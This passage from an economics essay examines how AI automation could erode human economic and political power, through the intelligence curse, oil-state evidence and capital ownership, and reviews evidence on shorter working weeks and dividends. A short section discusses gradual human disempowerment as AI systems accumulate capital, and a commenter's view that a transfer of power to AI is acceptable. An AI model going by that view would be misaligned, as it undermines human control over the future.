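P = w_h·L_h / (w_h·L_h + w_a·L_a)

where w_h and L_h are the wage and the amount of human labour, and w_a and L_a are the same for AI. By this measure, the retired nurse has no economic power at all, and neither does someone who owns a data centre. Stiefenhofer then assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work. With a steep decline (a decay constant of 5) and AI earning up to as much as people did originally, the human share is 8% when AI does half the work. With a gentler decline (a constant of 1), it is 61%. But Stiefenhofer also expects the pay of AI labour to approach zero, and if it reaches at most 1% of the original human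 wage, the human share is 90% even with the steep decline. The formula is a clear definition of one kind of power, but it is no evidence that people will lose it.

People could use the state to correct the economy, by taxing AI firms or requiring human approval for certain decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power also shapes politics, because firms lobby and governments court the firms that pay their taxes. States also depend on human officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and AI could take over those jobs too. People who lose economic power may therefore also lose the political power they would need to win it back. The same loop could also work in people's favour. If voters secured a large public share of AI profits early on, they would have more money to defend it later.

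### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of taxes on its citizens' work. A government that taxes work has a financial reason to build schools, roads and fair courts, because people who are healthier, better educated and freer to do business earn more and pay more tax. A government funded by oil has less reason to build them. Drago and Laine expect states and companies to lose the incentive to invest in people when most of their income comes from AI, and they call the result the intelligence curse.

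They use teachers to explain why a lasting preference for human workers would not solve the problem. Parents may still want a human to teach their children. But if the children will never earn taxable income, the government gains no revenue by paying for their schooling, and the parents may have no wages to pay for it themselves.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They write that the curse is taking hold once a government's revenue looks more like that of the resource states than the OECD average. Norway is a reason to doubt this test, since its people are among the richest and freest in the world. A shift towards AI revenue would show that the government's incentives had changed, but not how it would treat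 its citizens.

The most obvious remedy is to tax AI and use the revenue to replace people's lost wages, but this runs into the same problem, because the government would come to depend on AI companies instead of workers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI systems process, urges governments to act before they lose their reason to care about citizens. A government that didn't tax AI, however, would have little to give people without wages. Even with the tax, people would need other means to protect their influence.

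The comparison with oil also assumes that AI earns its owners large profits. An oil field can stay valuable for decades, but an AI model loses much of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. If competition keeps prices close to costs, most of the gain goes to customers, through lower prices, and to the owners of scarce chips, land and energy. Governments and AI developers would then have a smaller windfall to rely on.

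### Children, pensioners and voters

Rich societies already support many people whose work they do not need. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out that farm children used to work from as young as five. When machines made families richer, parents sent their children to school instead, and governments outlawed most child labour. Over the past century, public social spending in developed countries, including pensions, health care and support for disabled people, rose from less than 10% of GDP to between 15 and 35%. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil accept that wages would probably collapse under full automation, but they expect this spending to keep growing and most people to live far better than today.

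They have a commercial interest in this conclusion. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but social spending has in fact risen.

Children are a weaker example than pensioners because a government that pays for a child's schooling can expect to tax her earnings later, which is the incentive that Drago and Laine describe. It can expect no such return from a pensioner, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. Pensioners vote, and workers support pensions because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Full automation would not abolish votes or family ties, but it would remove the working majority whose taxes and cooperation governments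 now need. The history of pensions therefore cannot show how a government would treat a country in which everyone was retired.

Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could let everyone retire at 18 on more than $150,000 a year. For about 270 million adults, that would cost some $40 trillion a year, which is more than current American GDP but only about an eighth of GDP after the tenfold rise. The government could therefore afford the payments, but whether it would choose to make them is a political question.

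To show that it would, they argue that rich people have only modest political power. Campaign spending has small effects on votes, and the wealthy have failed to abolish progressive taxes or large welfare programmes, though many would presumably like to. This is good evidence about the present, but it comes from countries whose economies, armies and civil services depended on other people's work. It does not show how much power the rich would have without that constraint.

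Barnett and colleagues also present Qatar as an example of what the future could look like. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, but most government benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. This is strong evidence against the idea that people must be needed to prosper. It also shows that being needed is not enough, since citizenship law excludes the migrants from most of these benefits. Qatar's citizens have leisure and high incomes, but they cannot vote out the hereditary emir who rules the country.

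People who can vote out their government have legal influence that does not depend on their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a special kind of corporation for AI agents, says that safeguards against disempowerment will have to be political. Voters without jobs could still tax AI firms, restrict what AI systems may do, and decide whether those systems may own property.

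*What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of several thousand workers, provides some evidence of how people who expect to lose their jobs would use their votes. It compared workers' political views with how strongly they expected AI to replace them within ten years. Among people who valued work for its contribution to the community, and among those who worked for status, those who felt more threatened were more in favour of redistribution. In the first group, a one-standard-deviation increase in the perceived threat went with an increase of only 0.12 standard deviations in support for redistribution. People who worked mainly for the money were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's political system, and in Britain they were more in favour of dismantling existing institutions than people who enjoyed the work itself. Voters may therefore demand a share of the gains, but some may also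 turn against the institutions that could provide it.

### Whether owning capital would be enough

If wages lose their importance, people could live on shares in the companies that own the machines, and shareholders have votes. Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that this would not protect their influence, because European aristocrats were in the same position before the Industrial Revolution. They controlled politics and owned most of the land, which was then the main form of capital. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, in many countries without a violent revolution.

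Millidge gives several reasons. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and much of the profit went to newcomers who had started with little and reinvested their earnings. Landowners could not have bought a share of every firm, because many of the fastest-growing ones did not need outside investors. Even today, an index fund does not include most start-ups. Shareholders also have little control over managers, who know the business better, and they would probably have even less control over AI systems that thought faster than they did.

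Small losses can also add up. If people lose 1% of their remaining share of the world's capital to AI systems in each round of investment, they keep 0.99ⁿ of their original share after n rounds, which is half after 69 rounds and 5% after about 300. This assumes that AI systems can own property and never lose any back to people. If the law does not let them own anything, all capital still belongs to people, companies and governments, however fast the economy grows. Millidge also expects most people to become richer in absolute terms, and human political power to outlast human economic power.

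Some people think a falling human share would be acceptable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one commenter compares AI systems to children, who also inherit the future from their makers. If AI systems deserve to control the future as children do, a peaceful transfer of power to them is much less troubling. This disagreement is about values rather than what will happen, and the argument would do little to reassure someone who thinks AI systems have no interests of their own.

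Even if people keep all the capital, a few of them may end up with most of it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, probably because they could afford better managers and had access to more investments. The rich also save a larger share of their income. If a large fortune grows by 8% a year and a small one by 4%, the ratio between them grows more than sixfold in fifty years. Today most people can make up for having little capital by working, but they could not if wages were a tiny part of all income.

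*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that the state give each citizen a key to a portion of compute. Only that citizen could switch on the portion or lease it to others, so they could also withhold it. If the keys covered a fifth of the country's compute and all citizens refused to use them, a fifth of its AI would shut down, much as factories do in a general strike. One person's refusal would hardly matter, so citizens would have to organise as workers did. They would also need to prevent the government from overriding the keys and companies from building new data centres outside the scheme. If citizens received a monthly cheque instead, they could withhold only their votes and their spending.

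### Oil and democracy

Oil states are the closest existing test of what governments do when they can fund themselves without taxing work. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, and that people who pay little tax make fewer demands.

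Laura Paler's experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports part of this explanation. Villagers prompted to think about taxation monitored public officials more closely than those prompted to think about a windfall. If money from AI has the same effect as a windfall, citizens who receive it without paying tax may watch their governments less closely. The intelligence curse would then work through citizens' behaviour as well as governments' incentives.

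The evidence on countries that are already democratic is less clear. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it strengthens rich democracies with good institutions and weakens poorer ones. Norway, which fits the last pattern, had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for more than sixty years when it found oil, and its public investment fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Local studies suggest some damage even where people vote. In Brazil, a 10% increase in federal transfers to a town raised the corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points, and candidates for mayor were less educated.

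Who controls the money also matters. Between 1960 and 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross attributes the change to governments taking over oil fields from foreign companies in the 1970s, which gave them direct access to the profits. Public ownership of AI could therefore entrench an autocrat, although it might spread the gains fairly in a country like Norway. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites the public funds of Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi as proof that capable governments can turn concentrated profits into public wealth. But Abu Dhabi is not a democracy, so such a fund does not necessarily give citizens control over it.

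Autocrats with similar amounts of oil money have treated their people very differently. *Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine quote a more careful comparison, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

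Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Autocrats who feared a revolt built welfare states to prevent one. Their people thus had some influence apart from their work, because they could make the country hard to rule. Drago and Laine doubt that this influence would survive advanced AI, which could help a government detect opponents early and replace soldiers who might side with them. Rulers of oil states could pay soldiers but still needed them, so the record of those states may be too reassuring on this point.

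Some economists doubt that oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that a country's level of democracy did not change when its oil income rose or fell. Ross answers that a dictator may need years of high income to build a lasting system of patronage, and that their own data show a link between oil and weaker democracy after 1979. On balance, the research supports a narrower fear than Drago and Laine express. Money from AI would probably help existing autocrats stay in power, while its effect on an established democracy would depend on how strong the democracy's institutions already were.

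### Whether taking more leisure would speed the loss of influence

Once compute is abundant, the hours people work have little effect on their share of income. In Restrepo's model, if workers still receive half of all income, halving their hours reduces their share to a third. If the growth of compute has already cut their share from 50% to 1%, halving their hours only reduces it to about 0.5%.

Shorter hours could affect workers' bargaining power more while employers still need people, and could either raise or lower it. If many people cut their hours, labour becomes scarcer and employers have to offer better terms, but they also have more reason to automate sooner. A clerk whose employer could already automate his work might lose his job sooner if he asked for a shorter week at the same weekly pay, while an engineer who is harder to replace could ask for this without much risk.

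How people divide the work may affect their influence more than how much of it they do. If essential work takes 4,000 hours a week, 100 people can do it in forty-hour weeks, or 267 people in fifteen-hour weeks. A strike by either group would stop the same amount of work. With 267 workers, more households have a member who can withhold essential work, and more people understand how the system runs. But a larger group is harder to organise, and its members can more easily fill in for one another, so spreading the work would give more people influence only if the 267 stayed united.

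People with more free time could also attend political meetings, organise, or monitor officials, but there is little evidence that they would. In the OpenResearch cash trial, recipients who worked less spent most of the extra time on leisure. The villagers in Paler's study did not monitor their officials more closely when they thought about a windfall. Working less could still make political activity easier, since someone who works sixty hours a week may be too tired to follow the news, while a retired nurse could spend ten hours a week on a campaign.

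The choice between leisure and consumption leaves out saving. Someone who takes a $200 weekly raise as free time, or spends it on holidays, owns no more capital afterwards. Someone who saves it for ten years at a 5% return has about $130,000. If owning capital becomes the main source of economic power, people who work less and people who buy more will both have missed a chance to gain some.

Consumption preserves some influence, because firms that sell to people have to please them. A boycott by a tenth of households removes almost 7% of sales if households buy two thirds of everything an economy produces, but only 0.4% if they buy 4%. Firms that made food or films for people would still depend entirely on human customers, but firms that built data centres for other AI firms would not need to please them. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually operate this way.

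Stiefenhofer expects the opposite problem, in which firms produce ever more but cannot sell it because people have no wages. If that were right, firms would have a strong reason to support a basic income, and customers would keep considerable power. But the income from firms' sales goes to somebody, and the owners of AI could spend it on rockets or more data centres instead of goods for the public. Consumers on a basic income would also depend on whoever paid it. A government could end a boycott by cutting the payment, unless consumers could vote it out of office.

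## Laws, trials and proposals for a shorter working week

As long as employers need workers, governments and unions can turn higher productivity into free time by shortening the standard week. Several countries have done so since the 1980s, mostly without cutting weekly pay and often in the hope of creating jobs. Working hours fell, but employment rarely rose. More recently, some companies have tried a four-day week voluntarily, and OpenAI wants governments to encourage more companies to do so as AI improves.

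### France's 35-hour week

France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35 to reduce unemployment. A 1998 law gave firms with at least 20 employees until 2000 to comply, and smaller firms until 2002. Employees kept their monthly pay, so an hour of work became 11.4% more expensive (39/35 is 1.114). In return, firms that signed an agreement to shorten hours paid lower payroll taxes on low wages. The government had tried a voluntary version in 1996, which subsidized firms that cut hours and hired in proportion. *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* describes those subsidies as huge.

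*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) uses the later deadline for small firms to compare firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18. It follows both groups until 2001. The larger firms' average week fell by about two hours relative to the smaller firms'. The gap was less than four hours partly because some small firms switched early to get the tax cut. Employment in the larger firms did not change, total hours fell by 6%, and value added (what a firm produces minus what it buys from others) fell by only 1%, so each hour of work produced about 5% more.

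The tax cuts explain why employment held up. To separate their effect from that of the shorter week, Carry and colleagues compared firms with different shares of full-time staff and different wage levels, which determined how much tax they saved. They estimate that the shorter week alone would have reduced value added by 1.6% and employment by 4%, with less skilled workers bearing the job losses. Each job the tax cuts saved cost the government 63% of a year's wage. This breakdown is less certain than the combined effect because it requires more assumptions about how the firms would otherwise have developed.

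Earlier studies also found no overall gain in jobs. *The 35-hour workweek in France* (Estevão and Sá, 2008) compared employees of large and small firms and found that total employment stayed the same, but that firms shed some workers who had become more expensive. *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy* (Chemin and Wasmer) compared Alsace-Moselle, where employers applied the law less strictly for historical reasons, with the rest of France and found no significant difference in employment. However, *Can We Use Alsace-Moselle for Estimating the Employment Effects* (Godechot, 2016) questions whether the region is a suitable comparison.

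### Portugal, South Korea and Germany

Portugal offers a cleaner test because employers received no tax cut. In 1996 a new government lowered the weekly limit from 44 hours to 40, in two steps ending in 1998, and barred employers from cutting monthly salaries. Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, compared firms that had at least one employee above the new limit with firms that had none. In the affected firms, the average week fell by 2.5 hours, or 6%, and hourly pay rose by about as much. Employment fell by roughly 2% and sales by 4%, compared with the other firms. Employers hired fewer people instead of dismissing staff, which Portuguese law makes difficult. Sales per hour worked rose by 4.4%, which offset much of the increase in hourly wages.

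Some Portuguese firms had already moved to 40 hours under agreements with unions. They did not lose jobs or sales, and their productivity rose in line with hourly pay. Unions and employers probably agreed on early cuts where shorter hours cost least, so negotiation might not have helped the other firms. A national limit also applies to firms that cannot easily afford shorter hours.

Other studies of the same reform are more favourable. An earlier paper by Lopes and Tondini compared workers under different collective agreements and found only a small, statistically insignificant fall in employment, while sales held steady or rose. Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours found faster job growth in the local labour markets that the law affected most. Their results may include gains that a comparison of existing firms misses, such as jobs at new firms.

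South Korea lowered its standard week from 44 hours to 40 between 2004 and 2011, with start dates that varied by industry and firm size. Park and Park, in *The Impact of a Workweek Reduction on Labor Productivity*, report that annual output per worker rose by 1.5% in manufacturing establishments with ten or more employees, even though people worked fewer hours. They attribute the rise to more efficient production, while Park, in *When Less is More*, also credits additional machinery. Factories may be unusual in this respect, since some work, such as a nurse watching over patients, cannot be done in less time.

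Korea's next law, which capped the week at 52 hours including overtime from July 2018, had a smaller effect. Kang and Park (2023), in *Effects of the 52-hour Workweek Policy on Working Hours and Employment*, found that it reduced working time by only 0.7 to 1.6 hours a month (at most about 19 hours a year) and did not significantly change the number of regular employees. Average annual hours fell by 137, from 1,996 in 2017 to 1,859 in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Friday Half-Day Becoming Routine"*. Unless the effect of the cap grew over time, something else caused most of the decline.

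From 1985, unions in West Germany negotiated shorter weeks industry by industry to create jobs. Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022) report in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* that Jennifer Hunt compared industries that cut hours by different amounts and found that employment fell. The unions had insisted on keeping monthly pay the same, so hourly pay rose.

Batut and colleagues examined five national cuts to the working week between 1995 and 2007, in Portugal, Italy, France, Belgium and Slovenia. Within each country, they compared industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries where fewer did. Hours per worker fell by 1.3% more in the industries where many did. If employers had hired enough people to replace the lost hours, employment would have risen by about 1.3%. The estimate was a fall of 2.6%, which could be due to chance, but the data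 rule out a rise of 1.3%. The method cannot detect effects that reached all of a country's industries equally.

| Reform | Comparison | Weekly hours | Jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 39 to 35 hours, with tax cuts | Firms with 22–48 and 10–18 staff | −2 | No change | −1% (value added) |
| Portugal, 44 to 40 hours | Affected and unaffected firms | −2.5 | −2% | −4% (sales) |
| South Korea, 44 to 40 hours | Plants covered earlier and later | Lower | Not estimated | +1.5% per worker (manufacturing) |
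| Five European reforms | More and less affected industries | −1.3% (annual hours) | No significant change | No significant change |

The Portuguese results also suggest how employers would respond if AI could do more of the work. Job losses were larger in industries that relied heavily on machinery, where firms could more easily replace labour with capital. The insurance clerk in the earlier bargaining example earned $450 for a forty-hour week, and an AI system could have done the same work for $500. If a law cut his week to 32 hours at the same pay, forty hours of his work would cost $562.50, so the insurer would buy the system.

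### When shorter hours create jobs

Most of these laws are based on work-sharing, which means dividing the available work among more people. Suppose a firm needs 320 hours of work a week and employs eight people for 40 hours each. Each earns $800 a week and costs another $200 in insurance and training, so the firm pays $8,000. If everyone's week falls to 32 hours, the firm needs ten people for the same work. Its new cost depends on pay and productivity.

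| After the cut to 32 hours | Workers needed | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay falls to $640 | 10 | $8,400 |
| Weekly pay stays at $800 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Weekly pay stays at $800, and each worker produces as much as before | 8 | $8,000 |

In the first case, the firm creates two jobs at little extra cost, but the original workers lose a fifth of their pay. In the second, costs rise by a quarter, so the firm will probably raise its prices and sell less. If sales fall by a fifth, it needs only 256 hours of work, which eight people can do in 32 hours each, so the two new jobs disappear. In the third case, the workers make up for the lost hours, so the firm has no reason to hire anyone.

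Economists call the mistake of ignoring these reactions the "lump of labour" fallacy, because it means treating the amount of work as fixed when it depends on what people want to buy and what it costs to produce. The same objection applies to the fear that AI will take all the jobs, if it rests on the assumption that every task a machine does leaves one fewer for people.

But the objection does not prove that work-sharing must fail. The first case creates jobs, and the second can too if the government pays the extra $2,000. That would cost $1,000 a week for each new job, as much as the whole cost of employing the worker. Shorter weeks are more likely to create jobs if the cost per employee is low, if employers cannot simply order more overtime, and if unemployed people have the right skills. It also helps if machines can run for more shifts. Kellogg's six-hour shifts, for example, let the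 factory hire more people and still run around the clock.

An employer with little competition for staff may also be able to keep hours long and hourly pay low. If a law forces such a firm to raise hourly pay, more people may want to work there, and the firm may still profit from hiring them. Batut and colleagues point out that any such gain in employment would be temporary at best, since the firm could later regain its advantage by holding down pay rises.

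Protected weekly pay is one reason why actual cuts in working hours created so few jobs, but probably not the only one. Mikal Skuterud found no increase in employment even in Quebec, where the law did not protect weekly pay. *Working less for more* (Hanbury et al., 2023) reviewed 14 studies of economic effects and found small gains in jobs and unclear effects on productivity. The careful studies of compulsory cuts make large gains unlikely.

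### Forty per cent unemployment or a three-day week

AI could change this calculation by making each hour more productive before anyone shortens the week. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026) that a 40% unemployment rate and a three-day week are roughly the same thing. In a workforce of 100, 60 people working five days each do 300 days of work, the same total as all 100 working three days each. Most people would consider the unemployment a catastrophe and the three-day week wonderful, so it matters how society distributes the work. Tabarrok suggests declaring an "AI dividend" and creating more holidays.

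Tabarrok supports this with history. American hours per worker fell by about 40% after 1870 without a lasting rise in unemployment, and the share of a person's life spent working fell from about 30% to 10%. The decline in hours took about 150 years, at roughly 0.3% a year. If AI removed 40% of the remaining work in ten years, hours would have to fall by 5% a year to prevent unemployment, about fifteen times as fast as before.

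Someone who moves from five days a week to three at the same hourly wage loses 40% of her income, and she would need a 67% raise in hourly pay to make up the loss. If AI lets people produce the same output in 60% of the time, the economy can afford that raise, but her employer has no obvious reason to grant it. American workers' experience since the 1970s shows that typical pay can lag far behind productivity.

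It also leaves out differences between jobs. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers are nurses and 40 are translators, and AI takes over all the translation but none of the nursing. If a law limited everyone to three days a week, hospitals would lose two fifths of their nursing hours unless the translators became nurses. Work-sharing therefore works better when a technology saves every worker some time than when it replaces whole occupations.

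The economist Dean Baker makes a similar case with numbers in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (Baker, 2026). He starts with 150 million Americans who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total. If AI raises productivity by a third within a decade, he calculates, the same output would take 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker. This is a miscalculation, because 1,200 hours would require a 50% rise. A rise of a third would reduce the total to 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker. His argument still holds, since 1,350 hours is about as little as Germans work now and would allow a 30-hour week with seven weeks off.

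Employers could more easily afford Baker's plan than France's reform, because in Baker's example AI has already raised output per hour by as much as hourly pay needs to rise. French employers had to pay for shorter hours before productivity had risen. But Baker's plan uses the whole gain to shorten hours. If hours responded to higher pay as they have in the past, Americans would choose to work about 1,700 hours a year and earn 26% more, instead of working 1,350 hours for the same income. Some might want the shorter year if employers offered it, but Baker's calculation cannot show how many.

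### Four-day weeks at full pay

Supporters of the four-day week promise that employees can do as much in 32 hours as in 40, so the change costs nobody money. *Working a four-day week boosts employee well-being while preserving productivity* reports that 61 organisations in the largest British pilot agreed to cut working time by 20% for six months from June 2022, with no loss of pay. Staff reported less stress and burnout, and 56 of the organisations kept the shorter week after the trial.

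Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) combined trials of a four-day week from six English-speaking countries. According to HealthDay's *Four-Day Work Week Benefits Workers, Employers, Study Says*, the study compared nearly 2,900 employees at 141 organisations with about 290 at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose, while mental health improved less and physical health least. PsyPost reports no such changes at the comparison companies. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that 90% of the organisations kept the arrangement after six months. *A Four-Day Week Could Be the Best Employee Benefit* adds that the benefits lasted for up to a year.

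Employees in these trials cut their week by only about five hours on average, less than a full eight-hour day, so many still did some work on the fifth day or stayed longer on the other four. People who cut their hours more reported larger improvements. This is consistent with free time causing the improvements, but well-organised teams may instead have found it easier both to finish early and to stay cheerful.

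Referees for *Nature Human Behaviour* raised more serious objections to the study. The *Peer Review File* shows that the journal rejected a first version, which had no comparison group, in March 2024 and reconsidered after an appeal. One referee argued that firms that volunteer are likely to gain more than others, so the results are closer to an upper limit than an average. Another pointed out that employees who want to keep their day off have a reason to report that they feel well, and that people may feel better six months later because the season has changed. The published version added the 12 comparison companies, but the researchers did not assign firms to the two groups at random.

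Iceland's trials, which began in 2015, are even harder to interpret. They covered about 2,500 public employees, most of whom moved from 40 hours to 35 or 36 and so did not have a four-day week. Antti Kauhanen of the Finnish research institute Etla reviewed the reports on Iceland and Britain in *Nelipäiväinen työviikko* (2025) and found the evidence miserable. According to Kauhanen, the reports lacked a comparison group, sound measures of productivity and well-being, and measurements from before and after the change. Organisations that campaign for the four-day week had produced the reports. Fan and colleagues have since answered some of the objections about well-being, but not those about productivity.

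Smaller studies suggest that shorter hours may help people feel better. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review of shorter hours at full pay, found significant improvements in mental health in 9 of the 11 studies that measured it, and in work-life balance in all 11 that measured that. None found significant harm. Results are weaker when researchers compare participants with colleagues at the same employer. In *Evaluation of a Reduced Work Schedule and Housing Authority Employee Wellbeing*, participants felt less overloaded than colleagues who had not joined the scheme, but differences in stress were too small to distinguish from chance. Managers and client-facing staff also struggled to take the time off.

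The compulsory cuts are better evidence on output, because the firms did not volunteer. In both France and Portugal, hours per employee fell by about 6%, but output or sales per employee fell by only 1 or 2%. Workers made up for most of the lost time, partly by using new equipment. But these cuts took only two or three hours from a long week. Going from 40 hours to 32 without losing output requires a 25% rise in output per hour, and none of the compulsory reforms came close to that.

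### Proposals for a 32-hour week in the United States

AI might provide the missing productivity. In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposals for a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* quotes a proposal that governments encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week for a limited time, with no loss of pay and with output and service kept at their previous level. If the trial succeeds, the employer could make the shorter week permanent or give staff more paid time off.

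AI does not yet save most workers nearly enough time for a 32-hour week. The average American user saves about two hours in a 40-hour week but would need to save eight. About 9% of workers say they save that much. A trial at a software company might therefore succeed this year, while a supermarket would probably need more staff to run one.

Even where AI saves each employee eight hours a week, an employer can use those hours for something other than time off. Suppose ten people cost a firm $1,000 a week each, and AI makes them 25% more productive. The firm could give them all Fridays off at no extra cost. It could also do the same work with eight people and save $2,000 a week, or keep all ten working full time and sell more. To make Fridays off as attractive to the firm as cutting two jobs, a government might have to pay it $200 a week for each of the ten employees.

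In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), executives say they prefer to use the time AI saves for more work. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, described cutting an eight-hour task to two hours and then getting 20 hours' worth of work done. Shorter weeks are therefore unlikely to spread on their own unless staff are scarce enough to demand them.

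OpenAI sells the technology that would replace workers, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) reports that critics consider its proposals a cover for avoiding regulation. An employer can judge a 32-hour trial on its results whatever OpenAI's motives, but the proposal leaves the decision to employers and commits OpenAI to very little.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2024 would go much further. Over four years, it would lower the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours a week to 32, and it would forbid employers to cut weekly pay to compensate. Congress has not passed it. Under the bill, someone who now earns $800 for 40 hours would earn the same for 32, or $25 an hour. If her employer kept her at 40 hours, she would earn $37.50 for each of the other eight, and her weekly pay would rise to $1,100.

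Baker proposes a milder change in *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*. Overtime pay would begin at 34 or 36 hours, and the premium would rise from 50% to 75%, as a group of progressive members of Congress has suggested. If overtime began at 36 hours, the same woman would cost her employer $860 for a 40-hour week, an increase of 7.5%. Her employer might instead send her home after 36 hours, and she would then earn $720. Baker's plan would cost employers much less than the Sanders bill, but workers would bear part of the cost.

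Neither plan would reach many of the people whose time AI saves. American overtime rules exempt most salaried managers and professionals, and highly educated workers are the most likely to save time with AI. France dealt with a similar problem by giving managers extra days off.

### New limits in other countries

Outside the United States, several governments have recently passed or proposed shorter standard weeks. Carry and colleagues list Colombia, which is moving from 48 hours to 42, Chile, which is moving from 45 to 40, and Mexico, which in 2026 adopted a cut from 48 to 40. All three protect workers' pay and give employers no tax cut. Mexico's change raises the cost of an hour of work by 20%, nearly twice as much as France's did. If productivity grew by 2% a year and all the gains went to shorter hours, it would take more than nine years to offset that increase. Introducing the change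 slowly would therefore reduce the risk to jobs. Spain's parliament blocked a shorter week in 2025, after the government offered employers nothing to offset the cost, and a Brazilian proposal is still pending.

South Korea is considering a 4.5-day week. The Korea Times' *Gov't seeks passage of 4.5-day workweek bill this year despite industry pushback* (2025) describes a government plan to pass a law supporting firms that try it, then restrict contracts that include overtime in a fixed monthly salary. Such contracts let employers add hours without extra pay, so ending them could matter more than the official length of the week. The government wants annual hours to fall from 1,859 in 2024 to below 1,800 by 2030. If hours kept falling by about 20 a year, as they did from 2017 to 2024, they would reach roughly 1,740 by then.

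These laws would lose most of their effect if AI could do nearly all work. A limit on hours can spread the remaining work among more people, but it cannot increase employers' demand for human labour. While AI is still replacing occupations one by one, a higher hourly cost of labour might even speed up the replacement, as it would for the insurance clerk.

### Part-time rights, holidays and overtime

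A right to part-time work changes hours only for people who want to work less. Since the early 2000s, employees in the Netherlands and Germany have been able to demand shorter hours, and employers need a good business reason to refuse. In 2018 the German metalworkers' union IG Metall won its members the right to work 28 hours a week for up to two years and then return to full-time work. Pay falls with hours, so employers' hourly costs barely change. Such a right would not help the many American workers who want longer weeks.

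Its weakness is that people who use it may fall behind those who don't, at work and in the competition for positional goods such as houses. Hanbury et al. found evidence that shorter hours harm careers. A rule that applies to everybody avoids this problem.

Public holidays and a legal minimum of paid leave are the simplest rules of this kind. European Union law guarantees four weeks of paid leave a year, while American federal law guarantees none. Longer holidays explain much of the gap in hours between Europe and the United States, so this policy can change how much people work. Introducing it in small steps also costs little. For someone who works 46 weeks a year, one more week off is 2.2% of working time, the same share that AI was saving American workers by the middle of 2026. But employers would have to pay for that week even if AI saved their own staff no time.

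Overtime premiums discourage long weeks without banning them. Baker criticises President Trump for removing income tax from the overtime premium, because the exemption rewards the long hours that the premium was supposed to prevent. The exemption may have little effect on hours worked. France exempted overtime from tax in 2007, and Pierre Cahuc and Stéphane Carcillo found no significant change in total hours. Highly qualified employees declared more overtime, probably because employers could not easily check their hours. Taxes on long weeks would be hard to enforce in office jobs for the same reason, particularly if AI lets people work from anywhere at any time.

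### Dividends from publicly owned capital

The alternative to regulating hours is to give people an income that does not depend on how long they work. A dollar of unearned income reduces work more than a dollar from higher wages does, and it lets each person choose between time and goods. OpenAI also proposes a public wealth fund, which AI companies would help to finance. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes taxes on automated labour and direct payments to citizens from AI-driven growth, and The Decoder also reports higher capital gains taxes on top earners among the proposals.

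Since 1982, Alaska has paid every resident the same annual dividend from its invested oil revenue, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of similar states and found that the dividend did not reduce the share of people with a job, but raised the share who worked part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may not have fallen partly because residents spent the money locally, which created work for others. The dividend is too small to show what people would do if they could live on it.

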